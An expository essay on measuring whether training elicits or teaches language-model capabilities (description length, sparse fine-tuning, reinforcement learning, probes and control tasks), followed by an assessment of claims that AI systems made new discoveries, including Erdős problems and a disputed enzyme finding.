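| Example | Loss of the first model | Loss of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
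| 4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Minus 8 × 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| EDL | 2.0 bits | 7.6 bits |

The first model needed one example to learn what kind of answer was expected. The second kept assigning low probability to the correct answers and improved a little with each example. Comparing scores from before and after training would not show this difference.

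Donoway and colleagues explain the sum by imagining that Alice and Bob have identical copies of the untrained model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers to which the model assigns higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies on it. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the sum of the losses is the length of her message. Encoding *n* new answers with the trained model would still take *n* × *L* bits, so subtracting that amount leaves the part of the message that improved the model's predictions.

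EDL is zero when the answers are random, as it should be. With four equally likely options, the loss is 2 bits per example, so the losses on eight examples add up to 16 bits. The final loss on new examples is still 2 bits because there was nothing to learn, so the EDL is 16 − 8 × 2 = 0. The result is the same even if the model memorises all eight answers.

EDL therefore counts only information that carries over to new examples. If a model learns the birth years of a hundred invented people, its EDL is near zero, because those facts don't help it predict anyone else's birth year. A low EDL suggests elicitation only if the model has also become much better at new questions.

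The way EDL grows with the size of the training set can also help distinguish elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation, because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. In teaching, it may rise at first. Suppose a task involves ten separate skills and each example shows one of them at random. On average, it takes about 29 examples to see all ten. Until then, the model still fails on the skills it hasn't seen, and each new skill makes the whole set of examples more useful.

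### How little information can be enough

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies EDL to models from several families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that a few bits, often from a single example, can bring a model that already has a capability to a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model a capability it lacks to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

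It would be circular to call a task "elicited" because it took few bits and then conclude that elicitation takes few bits. Researchers need cases where they know what the model had learned beforehand. Donoway and colleagues took a task that a model had to learn from scratch and first taught the model a skill that the task required, such as multiplication. The information it then needed for the task itself fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence because the researchers had deliberately changed the model's prior knowledge.

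*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) limits the number of weights that training may change. Fine-tuning normally adjusts from millions of weights to all of them. In these experiments, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%.

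If each weight takes 32 bits to store, a hundred weights hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is too little for a course in arithmetic, so when changing a hundred weights greatly improves a model's arithmetic, nearly all of that ability must already have been elsewhere in the model. Ten thousand weights can hold 40,000 bytes, enough for a longish essay, so the training behind the 95% figure could have taught the model more.

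"Up to half" is also a best case, and part of the gap may have little to do with knowledge. A pretrained model that hasn't been trained to answer questions can score lower because it continues the text instead of answering, or answers in the wrong format. Adjusting a few weights could correct this without bringing out any hidden knowledge.

### When the number of bits misleads

EDL depends on how the model is trained. If researchers adjusted the first model in the table only slightly after each example, its losses might fall as slowly as the second model's, and its EDL would then also be 7.6 bits. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because training methods differ in how efficiently they use examples. That's reasonable for studying training, but when the goal is to find out what a model had stored, only comparisons that use the same training method are safe.

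Answer format causes a similar problem. If the training examples all read "The answer is Paris" and the model would output only "Paris", its loss on the first few examples is high because of the wording, not the geography. EDL rises early and then levels off, which can hide the slower growth that would indicate teaching. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the text that contains the answer.

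The measure also gives little weight to rare skills. If a model learns a rule that saves one bit on each question it applies to, but it applies to only 2% of questions, the model's average loss falls by 0.02 bits. Someone could thoroughly teach the model an unusual and dangerous skill and barely change the total.

The problem is harder when one example selects among many rules. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could correctly reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A single example shows which sort of reply the user wants, and the model can then do the whole task. Donoway and colleagues treat this as a case of elicitation, because the example only determines which of its abilities the model uses.

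They also claim that a yes-or-no answer can have far more than one bit of mutual information with the correct rule. This can't be right, because mutual information is an average, and a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit on average. A particular answer can still be very surprising. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" would identify the rule, and its surprise would be exactly 10 bits. But that happens once in 1,024 times, and the average information from the question is only about 0.01 bits.

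Even with the arithmetic corrected, it is unclear how many rules a model can choose among before we stop saying that it already had the right one. Leibniz's marble is a good comparison. If a block's veins mark out four figures, a sculptor needs 2 bits to specify which one to carve. A plain block allows any figure, so he has to specify the whole statue, and it would be odd to say that the statue was already in the stone. EDL measures roughly how much training had to specify, as the sculptor did. It can show that one model needed far less than another, but it doesn't give a number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins.

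### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems, an automatic checker rewards the right answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution. Every rewarded solution came from the model itself, so one could say that training only made its good answers more frequent. But a model that used to fail nearly every time and now succeeds nearly every time certainly seems to have gained something.

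Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for the set of outputs a model can practically produce with a limited number of tries and limited computation. They propose that training elicits a capability if it makes some of those outputs more reliable, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

The word "practically" is essential because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking every model can already produce every proof. This is another form of the problem of logical omniscience, and a similar solution is to set a limit on effort.

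Many forms of reinforcement learning penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training has a simple formula. If the original model gives an answer *y* with probability *p*₀(*y*), and the answer earns a reward *R*(*y*), then the trained model's probability is proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the original probabilities and does nothing else.

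The change can still be large. Suppose the original model gives the right answer 1% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model is right 99.6% of the time. On a chart of test scores this would look like a new ability, but the original model would have given the right answer too if asked a few hundred times.

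If the right answer's original probability is one in a billion, the same formula raises it to only about 0.002%. Even that is optimistic in practice, because training can reward an answer only after the model has produced it, which would take a billion tries on average.

Li and Liu distinguish this from cases where the training process itself makes a solution reachable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It will solve the whole problem by chance only once in ten billion tries, so if training rewards only final answers, the model will almost never be rewarded. But if a checker can reward each step, the model can learn the steps one after another. Searching among partial solutions, using tools and getting outside feedback can have the same effect. Li and Liu regard such training as moving from eliciting an ability towards creating one.

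Experiments so far have given mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that models trained this way did better than the original models when each had one try at a problem. With many tries each, the original models caught up and often did better, which suggests that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that much longer training produced models that could solve some problems the original models failed on every try.

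Both kinds of result are ambiguous. An original model that succeeds once in thousands of tries may have been lucky, as with the small model that got every problem in one set right at least once when there were only 30 possible answers. If it fails every time, it may have had too few tries. A model that gives the right answer once in a thousand tries on average has a 77% chance of missing it in 256 tries.

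A weakness of the proposal is that the classification depends on the number of tries. With 100 tries, that model has only a 10% chance of producing the right answer, so an improvement would probably count as creation. With 10,000 tries, it is almost certain to produce the answer, and the same improvement would count as elicitation. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget and say that it has no single correct estimate. They also report no experiments. But under their proposal, anyone who claims that training created an ability must at least say how hard they looked for it beforehand.

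They respond to the claim that reinforcement learning can create abilities by crediting the search, tools and feedback that accompany the reward. This is partly a dispute about names. If the whole process produces something the original model couldn't reach within any sensible budget, the model did not have it before training, whichever part of the process was responsible.

The proposal concerns what a model can do rather than what it has stored. An original model that solves a problem once in five hundred tries meets a lenient version of the capacity standard, but it may have worked out the solution on that try without having stored it beforehand.

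### Reading an answer from internal states

A probe is a small classifier that learns to identify particular content from the numbers inside a model as the model processes text, so the model does not need to give the answer itself. Questioning alone can show that models store facts they usually fail to recall, but a probe might find facts that no ordinary question brings out.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question relative to a method for scoring answers. The researchers collect many plausible answers, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Random scoring would give about 50%.

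External methods score an answer using only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which anyone running it can observe. The score can be the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, or the probability that the model would call the answer correct when shown it. Internal methods may also use the numbers that the model computes between its input and its output. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method ranks the answers clearly better than every external one.

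One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. In 1,000 tries, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Volvo" at least once but never "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset, so the researchers added that one by hand. The methods scored the answers as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
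|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. The definition depends only on the order of the answers, not on whether any score is high enough to act on.

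Gekhman and colleagues tested three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on about 1,700 questions. They chose questions about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

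These gaps are relative. If the best external method orders 50% of the pairs correctly, a gap of 40% means that the probe orders 70% correctly. It doesn't mean that the model contains hidden knowledge of another 40% of the facts.

On some questions, the model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 tries, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. This happened on 9% of the questions according to the paper's introduction, and on 7.2% under the slightly stricter conditions in its results. The model doesn't know these answers by the readiness standard, but it may know them by the storage standard.

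The way the wrong answers were chosen puts some external methods at a disadvantage. Gekhman and colleagues sampled them from the model, so they are answers it tends to write. When they had to add the correct answer by hand, it was one the model hardly ever writes. Ranking by the probability of writing an answer is then almost bound to fail, and in the Volvo example it does worse than chance. However, the 40% is a comparison with the best external method, which was always the probability of calling the answer correct. This problem affects that method less, but may still affect it somewhat, since a model is probably more likely to call an answer correct if it is the kind of answer it gives.

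The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 2,000 questions, while the external methods had no training. A better way of asking the model to check its answers might shrink the gap, and a better probe might widen it.

The hidden knowledge was of limited practical use. When the models answered by choosing the most probable word at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Even when the list always included the correct answer, the probe chose correctly only 32.0% of the time.

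### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe learns from examples, so its success might reflect what it learned rather than what the model learned. With enough examples and a flexible enough classifier, a probe could learn almost any task from the numbers inside a model, as long as those numbers identify the text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For comparison, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. ELMo could not have learned labels that the researchers had only just made up, so a probe that does well on the control task must have memorised them itself.

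The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its *selectivity*. They compared simple linear probes with more flexible ones that have an extra layer of computation:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Flexible, with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Flexible, with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

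The flexible probe with 1,000 units scores slightly higher on the real task, but it does nearly as well on meaningless labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe barely lowered its accuracy and made the result much more informative.

Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a model appears to contain more knowledge. Linear probes labelled 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first-layer probes may have been more accurate only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise, and so easier to memorise.

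Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Each random label depends on the word's identity, which the model's internal states contain, so those states help with the control task too.

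*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the model's internal states. If a probe reaches the right labels only after a lot of learning, the message is long even when the final accuracy is high. Donoway and colleagues call this work a forerunner of EDL. Both methods measure how much information had to come from the training examples.

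Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, presents them as the baseline for judging probes. Good controls now tend to test for the particular shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a reasoning trace will correct an answer when copied into another run. States from early in the trace succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how far along a state was. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes reported in the main text did better than their controls.

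*Inside-Out* reports no control task with random labels, but it partly answers the objection in other ways. Its probe is linear, which limits what it can memorise. More importantly, Gekhman and colleagues removed from the training set any question that appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no test answer was a person asked about in training. Learning who one person married does not reveal whom somebody else married, so the probe could not have learned the answers in training. The independent-facts test applies the same reasoning to a retrained model.

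The usual control task, which trains a probe on random labels, would add little here. Hewitt and Liang's probes could succeed on random labels because the same words appeared in training and in the test. In *Inside-Out* the test facts are new, so a probe trained on random labels would learn nothing that helps on the test and should rank the answers at chance.

The probe could still have learned to guess well. A Japanese novelist of the 1920s probably didn't marry someone with a modern Norwegian name, and a jazz musician is more likely to have recorded for a jazz label. The model's internal states contain plenty of such information. A linear probe might learn to combine it to judge whether an answer fits the question, and could then rank many correct answers above incorrect ones even if the model had never stored the marriage or the recording contract.

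Gekhman and colleagues made guessing harder by using wrong answers that the model had found plausible. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and not just detect whether the model knew the answer. They say they did not test whether other ways of training the probe would have caused the problems they feared.

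Even a perfect probe reading would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. To show that, researchers have to intervene, as Anthropic's did when they replaced Texas with California. A failed probe also does not show that the knowledge is missing. Deeb and Roger mention unlearned models in which probes found little, although other methods could still recover the knowledge.

The most useful control for *Inside-Out* would be a set of facts that the models cannot have stored, such as weddings after their pretraining ended. If the probe ranked the right spouse first about as often for those couples as for the couples in the original test, its success would come from clues in names, dates and professions. If it did much worse on the new couples, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the models had stored.

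## Judging reports that an AI system discovered something new

A report of an AI discovery usually claims both that the result is new and that the system worked it out. Either claim can be true without the other. A system may work out a theorem that was published decades ago, or it may repeat an unpublished result that a user once typed into it. So besides making the usual checks, a reader has to find out who else knew the answer and whether the system could have got it from them.

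### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and left hundreds of problems scattered across them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. In early 2023 he started a list for his own use and put it online, as Quanta Magazine reports.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

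Much of the trouble came from the words "found" and "unsolved". "Found" can mean either devising a proof or locating a paper that contains one. And a problem that Bloom's site listed as "open" was not necessarily unsolved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the searches, explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the label roughly meant at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems had that label. Sawhney eventually located one solution in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title too general to be much help to someone searching for a particular problem.

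Sawhney and Sellke claim only that they located published solutions to ten problems (for one of them, just to its second part) and found noteworthy partial progress on ten more.

There is no reason to think that GPT-5 worked out any mathematics on these ten problems. It may have read the papers during a web search or remembered them from training, and in either case it already had the answers. It was still useful, because it matched a problem with an obscure paper, which professionals had tried and failed to do.

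### The record since then

According to Scientific American, AI tools have helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since that October, mostly through the same kind of literature search. But some of the later proofs have no known predecessor.

The first was for problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that he had a proof from Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there was little risk of a lucky answer based on faulty reasoning. But Lean cannot check whether a proof is new. A forum participant called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore credits Aristotle with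 solving the problem autonomously, but notes that nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists.

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki that records such cases. It sorts them by how much people contributed and by whether comparable literature exists. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries, using data up to 30 June 2026. It gives two slightly different counts for each category:

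| Category in the wiki | Counts | Human involvement | Comparable literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 and 61 | Not significant | None identified |
| AI alongside literature | 24 and 25 | Not significant | Identified afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 and 38 | Not significant | Known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 and 132 | Significant | Varies |
| Literature search | 77 and 84 | – | What the search was for |

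A proof that turns out to have a predecessor thus stays in the record, but under the second category instead of the first. This seems right, because an old paper shows that the result was not new to the world, but the system may never have read it. Finding the paper raises the possibility that the system recalled the proof, which previously had no known source.

The counts can also be used to estimate how many of the 57 standalone proofs in the first category have earlier results that nobody has found yet. If searchers find four out of every five earlier results that exist, the 24 they have found imply about 30 in all. That leaves six undiscovered, or about one in ten of the standalone proofs. If searchers find only half, another 24 remain undiscovered, or about four in ten. Nobody knows the true rate, and the calculation assumes that people have searched equally hard in every case.

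Broader tallies of AI discoveries need the same caution. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 conjectures, 14 of them connected with Erdős, that papers with substantial AI use claim to have fully resolved. It presents the list as evidence of the kinds of claims people are making, and explicitly not as a definitive count of open problems that AI has solved.

### Questions with unpublished answers

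Searching for a predecessor after the event is slow and never quite finished. The alternative is to choose questions whose answers nobody has published.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proofs for all ten but kept them encrypted until 13 February 2026 so that the AI systems could not see them. Because the proofs existed, somebody could already judge the systems' answers.

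In this first round, anyone could work on the questions for a week. The organisers set no rules and did not grade the solutions. A correct solution is therefore hard to interpret, because a mathematician could have steered the system away from dead ends or picked the best of a hundred attempts. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the general claim about AI's abilities as a template: some tools will accomplish some research tasks, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. A report of a single solved problem usually omits most of these details.

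*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a stricter second round. The organisers tested and graded four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs that academic teams built around publicly available models. The organisers also released the referees' reports, so outsiders can see why a proof passed or failed.

This design makes it very unlikely that a system simply recalls the contributor's proof, but it has gaps. Even if nobody has posted the proof online, a closely related one may be in print under different terminology. A contributor may have discussed the problem with a chatbot while working on it. The questions also carry a hint, almost impossible to remove, that each has an answer within reach of current mathematics. Somebody working on a real open problem doesn't know that, and may spend years on a statement that is false or out of reach.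 The test also works only once, since any model trained after the solutions came out may have them in its training data.

The research group Epoch AI avoids the hint by using problems that nobody is known to have solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems from Bloom's list, each stated precisely in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Bloom's list as a whole would have made a poor test because the problems vary hugely in difficulty and in how hard anyone has tried to solve them. One of the organisers of *FrontierMath Erdős* had criticised others for using it that way. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website popularised them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The most notable exception is problem 90, about how many pairs among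 *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For the new set, the organisers picked the problems that looked hardest and most interesting. They also made sure, as far as they could tell, that solving one would not immediately solve another, so that each solution would be a separate success.

The label "open" is stronger evidence that no solution has been published for widely studied problems than for the ones in Weil's announcement. Problem 508, for example, asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have worked on it since about 1950 and would almost certainly have noticed a published solution. The label is very weak evidence when only three people have ever looked at a problem.

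The solution to even a famous open problem may be a close variant of a known proof. A system may recall an argument from a neighbouring field, change two steps and settle the question. That would be a real solution, and on most accounts a discovery, but it would involve more recall and less working out than the headline suggests. *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that experts can need time and attention to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work, so this is rarely clear on the day of the announcement. Partial results also need care. The paper still counts problem 12 as open, although two of its three parts are settled, and problem 138, where only a variant that Erdős also posed has been resolved.

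### The enzyme and the unpublished dissertation

In biology, a dispute in September 2026 was about what people had told Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme system, which Anthropic calls ART, is in the DNA of jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The row looks like part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Goel (2026) points out in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the reverse transcriptase was already known. The claimed novelty was the repeats and the partner gene.

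Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, drawing on Anthropic's preprint. The scientists' only instruction to Claude was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents, copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks, then ran for 21.5 hours without human input. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

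Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. In Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Mestre says he first came across the enzymes in 2022. He had not published his findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about them with Claude. His group had also analysed the data from a 2022 experiment that Claude's agents later retrieved, and had told Claude what they found. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that appear to show Claude's extensive involvement in his research.

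Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

Both accounts could be true. Mestre's records are good evidence that some people already knew about ART, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, says that many people in the field knew about these systems. This evidence does not show where Claude got the idea. Anthropic's reply, if correct, rules out only one of the ways it could have reached Claude from Mestre.

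Chance is the easiest explanation to dismiss. Among thousands of candidates, some will look odd by chance, but Anthropic found in laboratory tests that the virus produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats. So the array is real, though nobody yet knows what it does, and the team has not shown that the enzyme is active.

Recall is harder to assess. Apart from the private chats, one possible source is a 2023 patent filing that covered a number of reverse transcriptases, including the ones Mestre had found. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so Claude may have read about the enzymes even if nobody misused the chats. A few drafts from the chats would be a tiny part of a model's training data, and even strong models often fail to retrieve rare facts from much more prominent text. This makes recall of Mestre's unpublished work less likely, but it doesn't replace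 a search of the training data by someone outside the company.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that Claude worked out the discovery itself. The run transcripts show the agent noticing the repeats in the sequence, and the model has internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. I would expect both even if Claude had help, because the repeats were in the text it was reading.

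 The harder thing to explain is why the agent was looking at that stretch of DNA in the first place.

How much Claude found on its own depends on the brief. As with leading questions, the check is whether the scientists would have written the same brief if jumbo phages had no such repeats. They gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases and did not publish the exact prompts. If one of the five came from a jumbo phage, or if the brief mentioned repeats, they had already narrowed the search a great deal. People also chose which of the 19 reports to follow up. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist in Texas, who notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search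 involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

His second suspicion is easier to test, since Anthropic could publish the prompts at any time. Until it does, the evidence supports the claim that an agent noticed the repeats, but doesn't show how much people guided it to them.

Mathematicians had a similar argument earlier that month. After OpenAI claimed to have solved a major problem, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and a colleague had used OpenAI's models while working on their own solution. OpenAI denied training its models on his conversations.

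### A model trained only on older text

In principle, researchers could settle such disputes by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it for a result discovered later. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested using a cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether the model could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

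In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues tried the design with a simpler program, one that learns relations between words. They trained it on the abstracts of materials-science papers published before a given year, then had it rank materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. Across 18 cutoff years, its top 50 candidates were on average about eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. This is good evidence that old text contains clues to later work, but the result partly measures how well the program predicts what researchers will try next, which is easier than predicting what will succeed.

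Some language models are trained only on text from before a fixed date. Economists have trained a series of models whose cutoffs are a year apart, because a model asked to predict share prices from old news may reproduce the actual outcome from its training data. For historical research, a group at the University of Zurich has trained small models with cutoffs at 1913 and several later years.

Einstein's work shows how such a test could go wrong. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory gave about 1.7, roughly twice as much. A model with a 1911 cutoff that answered 0.83 might be recalling his paper, while an answer of 1.7 would match a result from after the cutoff. But suppose the tester says that the published figure is too small and asks by what factor. Two is the obvious first guess. Even asking about starlight is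 a hint, because physicists in 1911 had many puzzles and the tester chose one that turned out to matter. If there were 64 equally promising puzzles, choosing the right one would give the model 6 bits of information before it answered.

Later text can also leak into the training data. A library may date a scanned book to 1905 even though the scan includes an introduction from 1950. Developers who fine-tune an old-text model for conversation often need examples, and if a modern model writes them, they may contain some of its knowledge. Testers can look for leaks by asking about later events that nobody could have inferred, such as the name of the man who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. If a model does better than chance on such questions, its training data includes later text. Even if it fails them all, the data may still include a stray page about relativity.

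Failure on the main question would mean little either way, because the model may just be too weak. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models.

For the enzyme, the cutoff would need to fall before Mestre's first upload. The testers would also have to freeze the databases and the literature search at that date, or the agents could read the answer during the run. Somebody who had never heard of ART should write the brief. An older model might fail for lack of ability, so the testers could plant artificial repeats beside other enzymes to check whether it can find them. If the older model found both the planted repeats and ART, Claude would not have needed Mestre's drafts. If it kept finding the planted repeats but missing ART, while the newer model found both, his first suspicion would deserve much more weight.
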